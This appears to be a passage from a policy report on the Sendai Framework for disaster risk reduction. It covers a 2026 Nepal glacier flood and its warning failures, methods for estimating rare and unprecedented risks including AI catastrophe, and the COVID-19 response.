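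Target E called for a substantial increase in the number of countries with disaster risk reduction strategies by 2020. The number with a national strategy more than doubled, which most people would call substantial, but in 2023 about a third of countries still had none. The UN also noted that governments still had a lot to do to carry out their strategies. Governments score their strategies against ten criteria, such as whether a strategy aims to prevent new risk and whether it includes follow-up. None of the criteria concerns how large an event the strategy could handle.

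Reporting on the targets has improved, but many reports are incomplete. By June 2025, 167 countries had reported, according to the closing statement the UN published for that month's Global Platform. As of March 2024, only 57 countries broke down disaster deaths by sex, only 45 did so for people affected, and 112 said they had a national database of disaster losses. Countries with little administrative capacity have the most trouble reporting, and they are often the ones where disasters do the most harm.

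### Who pays for prevention?

Prevention gets a small share of disaster funding. From 2010 to 2019 donors gave about $133 billion in disaster-related aid. About 90 per cent paid for emergency response and about 4 per cent, or $5.5 billion, for reducing risk beforehand. The $3.5 billion in the table above is for a single year, but the two counts probably include different things, so they are not evidence of a surge in spending. The UN reported in 2024 that countries still spent mainly on preparedness and response, and so kept repeating a cycle of disaster and reconstruction.

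Lack of evidence does not seem to be the reason. UNDRR says that the benefits of investments in high-risk, low-income countries regularly exceed the costs by more than ten to one. Kamal Kishore, the head of UNDRR, believes that understanding of disaster risk has never been better, but he says in Devex's *UN disaster chief urges integrating risk reduction in development finance* that "all of that understanding is not underpinning our development thinking".

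Rare hazards make the problem worse. Suppose a sea wall costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage from a once-in-500-years flood. The expected saving is $2 million a year, so the wall would be expected to pay for itself in five years. But the chance that the flood comes during a minister's four-year term is less than 1 per cent. A minister who funded the wall would almost certainly see no benefit from it in that time, and voters could reasonably ask why the money had not gone to schools.

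New money tends to go to coping with disasters. At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, the UN launched a financing platform that aims to secure more than $3 billion by 2030 to protect 75 million people from climate shocks. According to FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026), the platform is meant to make humanitarian responses faster and more predictable. This is useful, but it does not make the shocks smaller or reduce people's exposure to them.

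### Weather first, technology a distant second

Governments brought man-made hazards into the scope in 2015, but most of the work since then has been about weather and climate. None of the examples in the UN's 2024 account of progress on the first two priorities is about an industrial accident or a technology. They include climate information, new disaster laws in Tonga and Chile, and a German strategy that links disaster risk to climate adaptation.

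The largest new programme under the framework has the same emphasis. In March 2022 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced Early Warnings for All, which aims to protect everyone on Earth with a warning system by the end of 2027. Its designers took the four elements of early warning that governments had agreed in Kobe and gave each to a lead agency:

- UNDRR leads on knowledge of the risks.
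- The World Meteorological Organization leads on monitoring and forecasting.
- The International Telecommunication Union leads on getting warnings to people.
- The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies leads on preparedness.

The UN put the programme's cost at $3.1 billion for 2023 to 2027. The programme covers dangerous weather, water and climate events, so it excludes hazards such as chemical leaks and cyberattacks.

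There are good reasons for this order of priorities. Floods, storms, droughts and heat happen every year and affect far more people than industrial accidents do. Other agreements, several of them binding, also cover some technological hazards. A 1992 UN convention covers industrial accidents that cross borders, mainly in Europe, and two 1986 conventions require states to report nuclear accidents that could spread and to help each other respond.

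Still, no such treaty covers most of the world's industrial sites. In August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. Officials had known for years that the chemical was there, and some had asked in writing for its removal. The explosion fell within the scope of the Sendai Framework, but the framework did not oblige anyone in Lebanon to act on those requests.

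### The Nepal floods of August 2026

Flood warning has had more attention than almost anything else in the Sendai period, but it failed badly in Nepal in 2026. On the morning of 26 August, a mass of glacier ice and rock broke away high in the catchment of the Lhende Khola, a river on the border with China. *Bhotekoshi–Trishuli Catastrophic Flood Report* (Chand, Kayastha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the collapse may have moved more than 142 million cubic metres of ice, rock and sediment. The debris may have briefly blocked the river before the water burst through.

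The flood ran down the Bhote Koshi and Trishuli rivers to the plains. By 3 September the national disaster authority had counted 1,252 dead and 4,216 missing, according to PreventionWeb's *During Nepal floods, decentralized, community-based warning saved lives* (2026), first published by the news site Mongabay. The flood damaged 14 hydropower projects and dozens of bridges, and the government expects rebuilding to cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

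Most of the deaths probably occurred within the first hour or two, which makes the timing of the warnings important:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8.40 | The river gauge at the border sends its last reading: 1.62 metres and falling |
| 9.10 | A head teacher at Trishuli gets phone calls about the flood and sends about 900 pupils to higher ground |
| 9.15 | The first mass text message goes out, according to the forecasting agency |
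| 9.20 | The flood buries the empty school |
| 9.35 | The first mass text message goes out, according to the prime minister |
| 9.54 | A resident of Nuwakot district receives the 9.35 message, along with the flood |
| 16.00 | The flood peaks at Devghat, 170 kilometres downstream, below the warning level |

The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (2026) is consistent only with the agency's version of events. If the alert had gone out at 9.35, the collapse would have happened 38 minutes earlier, at 8.57, but the flood had already reached the border by then.

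The warning system's first failure was in detecting the flood. Nepal's gauges raise an alert when the water passes a set level, which works for monsoon floods that rise over hours. This flood destroyed the gauges before the water reached that level. Belbase (2026), in *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system*, notes that two more stations stopped at 3.8 and 3.55 metres, also below their thresholds. The Department of Hydrology and Meteorology, the forecasting agency, learned of the flood from a local official's phone call.

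The messages were also poor. The 9.35 text asked people along the river to "remain in a safe location with high alert". It gave no indication of the flood's size or how much time people had, and it resembled the routine advice residents get every monsoon. It was only in Nepali, although the valley is on a popular trekking route.

Finally, the agency's legal mandate covers forecasts and warnings but not evacuation orders. Binod Parajuli, an official in its flood forecasting division, told Mongabay that even with full knowledge of the flood, "we don't have the authority to order evacuation". No law requires an evacuation when a flood is forecast, so the decision fell to whoever was in charge locally. A 2022 study found the same gap after a rainfall disaster that killed 120 people in 2021, and recommended binding procedures that link forecasts to action. Nepal had not adopted them four years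 later.

The power to evacuate would have made very little difference near the border, where everything happened within about seven minutes. Only monitoring of the glacier or fewer buildings beside the river could have protected people there. Further downstream, people had between half an hour and several hours, so an evacuation order could have saved many lives. But the agency did not know how large the flood was when it sent its first texts, and an official with the power to evacuate four districts might have hesitated. A fixed rule would have helped more than discretion. For example, the agency could treat it as a reason to evacuate when a gauge near the border stops transmitting, whatever its last reading was.

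Nepal does well on the parts of the Sendai Framework that governments can record as done. It adopted a national disaster policy and an action plan for 2018 to 2030, and its flood warning system texts hundreds of thousands of people. The failure was in the link between the forecast and the decision, which targets E and G don't measure in any detail.

The hazard was rare, but it had precedents. In 2021 an avalanche of rock and ice in Chamoli, in the Indian Himalayas, caused a flood that killed about 200 people and wrecked two hydropower projects. That avalanche was about a fifth of the size of the 2026 collapse. In July 2025 a glacial lake in Tibet drained into the Bhote Koshi itself, and the flood destroyed the main border bridge and killed several people. The Kathmandu Post describes the danger as a knowable risk that went unmonitored for years. As in Indonesia in 2018, engineers had designed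 the warning system for the usual cause of the hazard, and it failed when the cause was different.

Informal warnings worked better. The head teacher acted on calls from people who had seen the water or heard from someone who had. Chitwan, a district on the plains, had built one of Nepal's first flood warning systems on the same principle in 2002, with a volunteer who watched the river from a platform and sent a runner from door to door. These networks are cheap and trusted, but they depend on someone upstream seeing the danger and surviving long enough to call. Cell broadcast, which sends a message in several languages to every phone in an area within about ten seconds, would cost Nepal an estimated $1.75 million to $3 million. It would fix the delay and the language problem, but someone would still need to decide what the message should say.

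### How many people can act on a warning?

Nepal was an extreme case of a common problem. UNDRR's *Bridging the early warning to action gap requires building resilience at home* (2026) reports results from the World Risk Poll, a survey by the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Four in five people who had been through a disaster in the past five years said they had received a warning, but only 64 per cent of those warned were able to act on it. About 29 in every 100 people who had been through a disaster therefore had a warning but could not act on it.

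In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, just under half of the people warned could act, compared with 71 to 75 per cent in richer countries. Among people who had a household disaster plan and felt able to protect themselves, 83 per cent acted, as did 27 per cent of those who had no plan and did not feel able to do so. This does not prove that plans cause action, because people who make plans may also have cars, savings and somewhere to go.

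The true gap is probably wider than the poll suggests. Only survivors can answer a survey, and most of their experience is with familiar hazards such as storms and floods. People probably find it harder to act on a warning about a hazard they have never seen. Chandani Bhandari, who studies risk communication in Nepal, says people who receive a generic text often think nothing will happen to them.

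### What comes after 2030?

Governments have not started to negotiate a successor to the Sendai Framework. The UN is preparing to begin designing one in 2027, according to IRDR's *Leveraging science and technology for the post-2030 UN Agenda for Disaster Risk* (2026), a note for a scientists' meeting. Asia-Pacific ministers will meet in Sendai from 25 to 29 October 2027. UNDRR wants governments to take stock of progress and consider emerging risks at the next Global Platform, in Doha in 2028, according to its *Qatar to host the Ninth Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025).

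The early proposals mostly come from outside governments. GNDR wants disaster risk reduction to become legally binding, which the treaty talks in Manila in early 2027 could partly achieve. In May 2025, the UN Development Programme and Switzerland held a dialogue on the period after 2030. Its main message, according to UNDP's *Alternative Futures for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025), was that countries urgently need to change course on risks from disasters and climate change.

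No draft exists yet, and neither AI nor extreme risks have been prominent in the public preparations. UNDRR's research on existential risk has no formal standing in the negotiations. Both subjects are most likely to be discussed under the heading "emerging risks", which is broad enough to include them, but governments could spend that whole discussion on heatwaves.

The Sendai Framework's scope already takes in most AI accidents because it includes "man-made" hazards, so a successor would not need a wider one. The successor's negotiators would need to add some indication of how unlikely an event a country should prepare for and a rule about who must act on a warning, both of which governments left out in 2015. They would also have to move quickly, because preparations for the Sendai Framework began in 2012 and took about three years, and on a similar schedule a new agreement would take effect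 around 2031.

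## Can the frameworks measure a disaster that has never happened?

Governments measure disaster risk mainly by counting past losses. This works well for frequent hazards, badly for rare ones and hardly at all for hazards with no record. Analysts have several substitutes for a record, and some have proved useful, but for a hazard like loss of control of AI these methods mostly produce scenarios and opinions.

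### From loss records to average annual loss

Measurement starts with a loss database, which lists past disasters and the deaths and damage each one caused. With a long enough list, analysts can work out the return period of a loss, which is the average time between losses of at least that size.

People often misread return periods. A 500-year loss has a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any year, even if one happened the year before. UNISDR's 2015 assessment describes a 1,000-year record in which nine losses exceeded a certain level, at intervals of 60 to 200 years, so a loss above that level is roughly a 100-year loss. (The assessment gives its yearly probability as 0.1 per cent, which should be 1 per cent.) Even a 1,000-year loss has about a 5 per cent chance of occurring during the 50-year life of a bridge.

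A return period is also valid only while conditions stay the same. In a stable climate, someone who lives to 70 has about a 50 per cent chance of experiencing a 100-year flood. UNDRR (2025) puts the chance at 63 per cent for a person born in 1990 and 86 per cent for one born in 2025, because warming makes such floods more frequent.

The next step is a loss exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance of losing at least a given amount. To estimate how much a bad year could cost, a finance ministry picks a return period and reads the loss, called the probable maximum loss, off the curve. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2013* (2013) used a return period of 250 years, or a 0.4 per cent chance per year.

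The area under the curve is the average annual loss. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the loss from each possible event by how often that event happens, then adding up the results:

average annual loss = Σ (loss in event *i* × yearly frequency of event *i*)

UNDRR's 2025 assessment puts the average annual loss from floods at $388 billion and from tropical cyclones at about $120 billion.

### A rare hazard that ten years of data would miss

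Suppose a country faces two hazards. The first kills 100 people every year. The second has a 1-in-500 chance each year of killing 5 million. The average annual loss is:

(100 × 1) + (5,000,000 × 1/500) = 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 deaths

The rare hazard accounts for 99 per cent of the risk, but the country has a (499/500)¹⁰, or about 98 per cent, chance of getting through ten years without it. In that case, its database will show an average of 100 deaths a year. If the rare event strikes once, the ten-year average rises to about 500,100. Neither average is close to the true average of 10,100.

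The probable maximum loss at a 250-year return period would also leave out the rare hazard. It would be 100 deaths, because the event that kills 5 million people has less than a 1-in-250 chance of happening in any year.

This matters for the Sendai targets that compare one period's average with another's. If the risk in this country stays exactly the same for twenty years, the comparison could come out in any of these ways:

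| Rare event strikes | Chance | First decade's average | Second decade's average | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither decade | 96% | 100 | 100 | No change |
| In the first only | 2% | 500,100 | 100 | Deaths fall by 99.98% |
| In the second only | 2% | 100 | 500,100 | Deaths rise 5,000-fold |

The incentives are also wrong. A government that cut the common hazard's toll by a tenth would save ten lives a year and could report a 10 per cent improvement. If it instead halved the chance of the rare event, it would save an expected 5,000 lives a year, fifty times the common hazard's entire toll, but its figures would almost certainly not change.

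Real figures show a milder form of the same problem. According to UNDRR's *Monitoring the Sendai Framework*, average disaster deaths fell by 65 per cent, from 2.12 per 100,000 people a year in 2005–2014 to 0.75 in 2016–2025, not counting COVID-19. Deaths in the 2010 Haiti earthquake alone, averaged over the first decade and the world's population, come to about 0.3 per 100,000 a year, or a seventh of the baseline. The baseline has also risen since 2024, when the UN put it at 1.62, probably because governments have added old losses to their records.

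A target based on average annual loss would avoid the problem in the table, as long as the model included the rare event. The UN can estimate average annual loss, but has been cautious about doing so for every hazard in the Sendai Framework's scope. *Chapter 3*, the risk section of UNDRR's 2019 global assessment, moved the focus away from this measure and warned that some readers would be disappointed. It noted that the framework had added human-made hazards and others that are hard to represent. Average annual loss figures had returned by 2025, but the main ones were for floods, storms and earthquakes.

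Average annual loss also has a weakness, because it treats 10,000 deaths every year and 5 million deaths once in 500 years as equal. A government can plan hospitals and budgets around the yearly deaths, but it might not survive a disaster that kills 5 million people.

### When there is no record at all

Even if a disaster has never happened, the years without it are evidence about its probability. If its yearly probability is *p*, the chance of 70 years passing without it is (1 − *p*)⁷⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.2 per cent. Seventy years without the disaster therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 4.2 per cent. They cannot exclude a 1-in-25 chance each year, which would be an emergency. Ruling out a 1-in-500 yearly chance with the same confidence would take about 1,500 years without the disaster.

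The calculation assumes that the probability is the same every year, so it can't use the full 70 years without a catastrophe since researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop in 1956. The AI systems of 1970 could not have caused a catastrophe, and systems like today's have existed for only a few years. Three years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above 63 per cent, which is almost no information.

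Events that would kill everyone pose a further difficulty, because people can examine the historical record only if no such event has happened.

### Physical models

UNISDR's *GAR Global Risk Assessment* explains why it does not rely on records: "Most catastrophic events have not yet occurred". Its modellers therefore simulated them. For earthquakes, they used known faults and past earthquakes to generate a large set of possible earthquakes, each with a frequency. They calculated the shaking from each one in 5-by-5-kilometre squares, then combined it with data on the buildings there and curves that link shaking to damage. The result is a loss exceedance curve that includes earthquakes nobody has experienced.

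These models are useful but rough. UNISDR says that its figures show only the order of magnitude and that experts used their own judgement to fill many gaps in the data. The 2013 tropical cyclone model covered wind damage but left out storm surge, which UNISDR expected to add substantially to the losses. In the 2025 assessment, one model estimates average annual earthquake losses at $108.5 billion from buildings alone. Another gives a lower total, $85 billion, even though it also counts deaths, displacement and disrupted supply chains.

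A model also contains only the events that its makers think possible. Before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, Japan's official forecast put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi within 30 years at 99 per cent, but it did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake for that coast.

Physical models work for hazards that have never been recorded if the physics is well understood, as it is for large asteroids. No equivalent equations describe how an AI system comes to act against its makers' wishes, or how people would respond.

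### Scenarios and stress tests

A scenario assumes that the event happens and works through the consequences. A stress test does the same to find out whether a particular institution would cope. For example, UNISDR tested whether governments could pay for a 1-in-100-year disaster. Later modelling in the 2025 assessment found that 61 countries could expect, at least once every ten years, a disaster that left them unable to meet their debts.

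In July 2004 officials in Louisiana worked through a scenario in which an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded New Orleans and killed about 60,000 people. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina did flood the city, but the scenario's death toll was more than thirty times too high. The exercise was mainly meant to produce plans, which officials had not finished when Katrina arrived.

The World Bank's disaster risk facility, GFDRR, notes in *Impact and risk* that a single scenario cannot represent the full range of what might happen. Scenarios can also be circular. *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* describes four possible worlds, according to whether catastrophic risk is high or low and whether humanity has crossed certain environmental limits. Global targets suffer in three of the four, which follows almost directly from how the paper defines the worlds. The paper sensibly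 recommends that the next Sendai agreement include targets for global catastrophic risk, but governments would still need something they could count to base those targets on.

### Near misses

Counterfactual analysis is the study of how an event that ended well might have ended badly. For example, in September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. But the reactor was running at low power, and someone closed a backup valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that the same mistake at higher power could expose the reactor core. His warning did not reach other plants, and in March 1979 the same sequence of errors melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

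The US nuclear regulator then set up a programme to examine incidents at power plants and calculate how likely each was to lead to core damage. No US commercial reactor has had a meltdown since, though better training and equipment are part of the reason.

The 1977 analysis was correct and failed only because nobody acted on it. This is encouraging for hazards that have never caused a disaster, since there may be many near misses before the first one. But the regulator's calculation depends on knowing which safeguards remained and how often they fail. Analysts know this for valves and pumps, and would need to know it for any other technology they scored the same way.

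### Expert judgement

When there is no record or model, analysts can ask experts for probabilities. In the strictest version, organisers first ask questions whose answers they already know, then give more weight to the experts who did well.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, ran a large forecasting tournament with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. By the end, the typical specialist put the chance that AI would cause the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at about 12 per cent, while the typical superforecaster put it at about 2 per cent. The two groups had months to persuade each other, but their estimates barely changed.

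Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but participants also answered short-term questions. Superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave about 9 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to be wary of the lower forecast, though it doesn't prove that they also underestimated the danger, because a person can be wrong about the speed of progress and right that people will handle it safely.

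### Planning by severity

The last approach is to choose a severe event and prepare for it without estimating how likely it is. Since 2011, Japan's planners have done this for the largest tsunamis. In 2012 a government panel estimated that the worst case on the Nankai Trough, a fault off Japan's southern coast, would kill up to 323,000 people and send 34-metre waves to the town of Kuroshio. Scientists consider a great earthquake on this fault very likely within decades, but the panel did not estimate how often the worst case would occur.

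At first some older residents of Kuroshio thought it pointless to evacuate from a projected 34-metre wave. The town responded with drills and evacuation towers. In 2014 the national government set a goal of cutting potential deaths by about 80 per cent in ten years, but the revised estimate in 2025 was still 298,000 deaths, partly because better terrain data showed the water reaching further inland. The worst case has not happened, so these measures have not been tested against it.

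Planning by severity avoids arguments about probability, and it might have helped at Fukushima, where such an argument delayed action for three years. But it gives no guidance on how much to spend. A government that prepared for the worst imaginable version of every hazard would run out of money, so planners have to judge what is plausible, and that is a rough judgement of probability.

### How RAND compared AI with asteroids and volcanoes

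The US Congress passed a law in 2022 that required an assessment of global catastrophic risks. For the Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, examined six hazards. Most of the team worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often advises the US government. They reviewed the published research instead of running new models. Their findings on likelihood for four of the hazards are very different in kind:

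| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of asteroids |
| Supervolcano (a class larger than Tambora in 1815) | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but an incomplete record |
| Nuclear war | Estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
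| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The RAND team used "deep uncertainty" to mean that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models to use, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. They gave two reasons for not centring the assessment on probabilities. First, for new or poorly understood hazards, they would have had little confidence in any probability estimate, including one from structured expert judgement. Second, the six hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability times consequence would hide more information than it provided.

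Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. They also looked beyond deaths to damage to ecosystems, economies, governments and what they called human capability, such as people's health and control over their surroundings. This broader measure matters for AI because a loss of human control could be a catastrophe even if few people died.

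Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They found too little evidence that this would lead to a global catastrophe within the 30 years the assessment covers. They also found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take power from humanity in that time, and called the likelihood over a century unknowable. They reported surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016, 2019 and 2022, in which the typical respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5, 2 and 5 per cent respectively. They took the results as a sign of what the field thinks and a reason for more research.

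The team reasonably declined to give a number for AI, but "no compelling evidence" within 30 years still suggests a low probability, and many officials will read it that way. The team's description of existing AI as limited to a single type of task was doubtful in 2024 and is plainly wrong now, so the 30-year judgement needs revisiting.

Other researchers have drawn a different conclusion from the same sparse evidence. A study summarised in PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares solar flares, supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI, and finds that AI most likely poses the greatest risk. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, however, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI.

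In the assessment, Willis and colleagues recommend that governments develop plans once a risk assessment has adequate evidence behind it. For a hazard that has never happened, there might not be adequate evidence until the disaster occurs. They partly make up for this by also recommending that planners adapt to uncertainties they cannot resolve. But they marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because they saw too many undefined ways a catastrophe could happen. This seems too pessimistic, since governments have prepared hospitals and emergency powers without knowing what the next emergency will be.

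### Is an invented probability worse than none?

Critics of invented probabilities say the numbers look like measurements, so people use them that way. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people at 1 in 1,000 per year. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, more than ten times the average from all recorded disasters in 2005–2015. If the chance is instead 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, well below that of ordinary disasters. No existing data can distinguish between the two, so the guess would decide the whole budget. Seth Baum has criticized Toby Ord's estimates along these lines.

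A government that ignores a risk is in effect assigning it a probability of zero. TEPCO's managers did this when they ran the Fukushima plant as if a very high tsunami could not happen. Willis and colleagues similarly warn against "looking under the lamppost", or attending only to the risks that are easy to see.

Although no choice is neutral, that doesn't make any particular guess reliable. A better use of uncertain numbers is to work out how likely an event would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. For example, a safeguard might cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of a disaster that would kill 5 million people. If the government is willing to spend $1 million to prevent one death, the safeguard is worthwhile when the disaster's yearly probability is above 1 in 2,500. Ministers then need only decide whether they are confident that the probability is lower than that, and such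 confidence would be hard to justify for a hazard without a record.

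## What happened when a global hazard struck? The test of COVID-19

COVID-19 was the first worldwide disaster of the Sendai period, and specialists had expected something like it. The Sendai Framework had covered epidemics since 2015. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, appointed by the heads of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. A month later, experts in New York simulated an outbreak of a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million. In December, doctors in Wuhan, China, began to notice unusual cases of pneumonia.

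### What governments had ready in 2019

The Hyogo Framework paid relatively little attention to health, as Aitsi-Selmi and Murray (2015) point out in *The Sendai framework*, and the Sendai text gave it much more. In March 2016 officials and disaster specialists met in Bangkok to work out how to put this into practice. The programme in UNISDR's *International Conference on the Implementation of the Health Aspects of Sendai Framework* included lessons from a simulated pandemic that a Japanese and Thai relief team was to run the day before. Bruce Aylward of the WHO told the meeting that biological hazards "are part of the new normal and are here to stay", according to UNDRR.

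The International Conference on the Implementation of the Health Aspects of the Sendai Framework set out its recommendations in the *Bangkok Principles for the implementation of the health aspects* (2016). The document lists seven measures that "could assist countries". These include covering pandemics in governments' plans for all hazards, adding animal-borne diseases to risk assessments and early warning systems, and recording illness as well as death in loss databases. The advice was sensible but came with no deadline, budget or duty to report. Even Thailand, the host, was still working the principles into its planning some years later, according to UNDRR's *Helping the ‘Bangkok Principles’ take root in Thailand*.

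In 2019 the WHO published a fuller framework for managing health emergencies and disasters together. According to *Health Emergency and Disaster Risk Management Workforce Development Strategies*, the framework was meant to reduce hazards, exposure and vulnerability and to strengthen countries' capacity to cope. Governments had at most a year to act on it before the pandemic.

The International Health Regulations were older than the Sendai Framework and, unlike it, legally binding. Governments revised them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and the revised version came into force in 2007. Under the Regulations, a state must tell the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak might be an international emergency. It must also maintain core capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. States face no penalty for failing to meet these obligations.

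Governments reported on their own core capacities, much as they had scored themselves under the Hyogo Framework. The global average was 64 out of 100, according to *COVID-19* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response at the request of the WHO's member states. The panel also looked at two measures less open to self-interest. In the first, the Joint External Evaluation, outside experts assess a country at its invitation, and 98 countries had done this by 2021. The second was the Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019 by two American institutions and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from public information and ranked the United States first.

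Preparation was also underfunded. In 2016 an expert commission estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century, and proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide to prepare for them. That would come to $450 billion over the century, so preventing 7.5 per cent of the estimated losses would have covered it. Governments did not come close to funding the proposal.

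### From the first cases to the declaration

The panel reconstructed the first weeks from documents and interviews:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends two urgent notices to hospitals |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2020 | The WHO formally asks China to verify the reports, and China describes 44 cases |
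| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts say publicly that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee meets and splits; Wuhan goes into lockdown |
| 30 January | The committee meets again and the WHO declares an international emergency |

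The WHO learned of the outbreak through public reports rather than a notification from China's government. One of the hospital notices leaked to the Chinese press within a day. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the coverage and wrote to the WHO, a disease-monitoring website published a translation, and the WHO's office in China found a public bulletin from Wuhan. The monitoring side of the system therefore worked well and quickly.

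The next three weeks were slower. A laboratory in Wuhan had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, nine days before any sequence became public. The US Congressional Research Service's chronology, *COVID-19 and China*, points to gaps in what China told the world and attempts by Chinese authorities to discipline people who shared information. The first WHO mission reached Wuhan on 20 January.

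The emergency procedure then cost another week. The loudest alarm the WHO can sound is a "public health emergency of international concern". Before sounding it, the Director-General must convene a committee of experts and hear from the affected country. Governments had added these steps in the 2005 revision, which left the Director-General less free to act alone. At the first meeting the committee could not agree. By 30 January it could, and the panel counted 98 cases in 18 countries outside China by then. (WHO's own timeline gives 82.)

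### What the declaration obliged anyone to do

A declaration of an international emergency obliges states to do very little. It allows the WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. On 30 January the committee advised countries to find and isolate cases early, trace contacts, and share data, and it recommended no restrictions on travel.

Many governments did roughly the reverse. They restricted travel from China, as the United States did the day after the declaration, but did much less to expand testing and tracing at home. The committee's advice on travel may have been wrong, since New Zealand and some other islands that closed their borders had very low death rates. But travel bans aimed at China did little once the virus was spreading in Europe and Iran.

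The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response said that too many countries chose to "wait and see" in the month after the declaration. It called February 2020 "a lost month", according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, which compared events with states' duties under the Regulations, similarly found that most countries acted only once the virus was clearly spreading widely within their borders.

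Waiting is very dangerous in an epidemic because cases multiply. If infections double every four days, an outbreak of 100 grows to 12,800 in four weeks, and a country that could have traced every contact at the start can no longer do so. On 4 February the WHO knew of 176 cases outside China. By 11 March, when it first called the outbreak a pandemic, it had reports of about 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

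### Did governments use their disaster agencies?

Some governments did, mostly for emergency powers and logistics:

- Italy declared a state of emergency on 31 January and put the head of its civil protection department in charge of coordination. Doctors found the first local outbreak three weeks later, by which time the virus had been spreading in Lombardy for some time.
- India ordered its national lockdown on 24 March under the Disaster Management Act, which parliament had passed within a year of the Indian Ocean tsunami. People had about four hours' notice.
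- The United States gave its federal disaster agency the lead in mid-March, after the health department had run the response for several weeks. By 11 April the president had declared a major disaster in all fifty states, for the first time.
- In Thailand, the disaster department's remit includes epidemics, but the prime minister ran the response through a new centre under a separate emergency law.

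None of these examples involves a government using its Sendai strategy to prevent or contain the outbreak, and researchers have rarely studied whether any did. According to *COVID-19 Response in Thailand and Its Implications on Future Preparedness*, which reviews Thailand's response under the four Sendai priorities, "there is hardly any country analysis" of this kind. The strategies may therefore have helped in places that researchers haven't studied.

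Health ministries usually took charge, which is reasonable because they have the doctors and laboratories. *Reflection of Challenges and Opportunities within the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an account of a UNDRR forum for Asia and the Pacific in December 2020, describes this as normal for a biological hazard. As the effects spread, governments also had to bring in schools, transport and tourism. The national platforms of the Hyogo and Sendai periods were supposed to be good at coordinating many ministries, so they should have been useful here.

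### Did readiness scores predict who would cope?

At first the scores seemed misleading. The panel found that none of the measures had predicted which countries would do well. The United States ranked first on the Global Health Security Index, despite scoring zero for public confidence in government, and had one of the highest death tolls in the world. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), one of the first statistical studies, found no link between either score and how fast countries detected the virus or how many people died.

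Several later studies found that higher scores went with more deaths. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed twelve studies of the index and mortality. Seven had found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three had found fewer, and three had found no clear link. (They counted one study twice because the relationship reversed after 2021.)

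There are two reasons to distrust such results. Better-prepared countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Better-prepared countries also count deaths more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan African countries about 9 per cent. If 1,000 people died in each of two countries with those rates, the first would report about 750 deaths and the second about 90, so the better-prepared country would appear to have had about eight times as many deaths.

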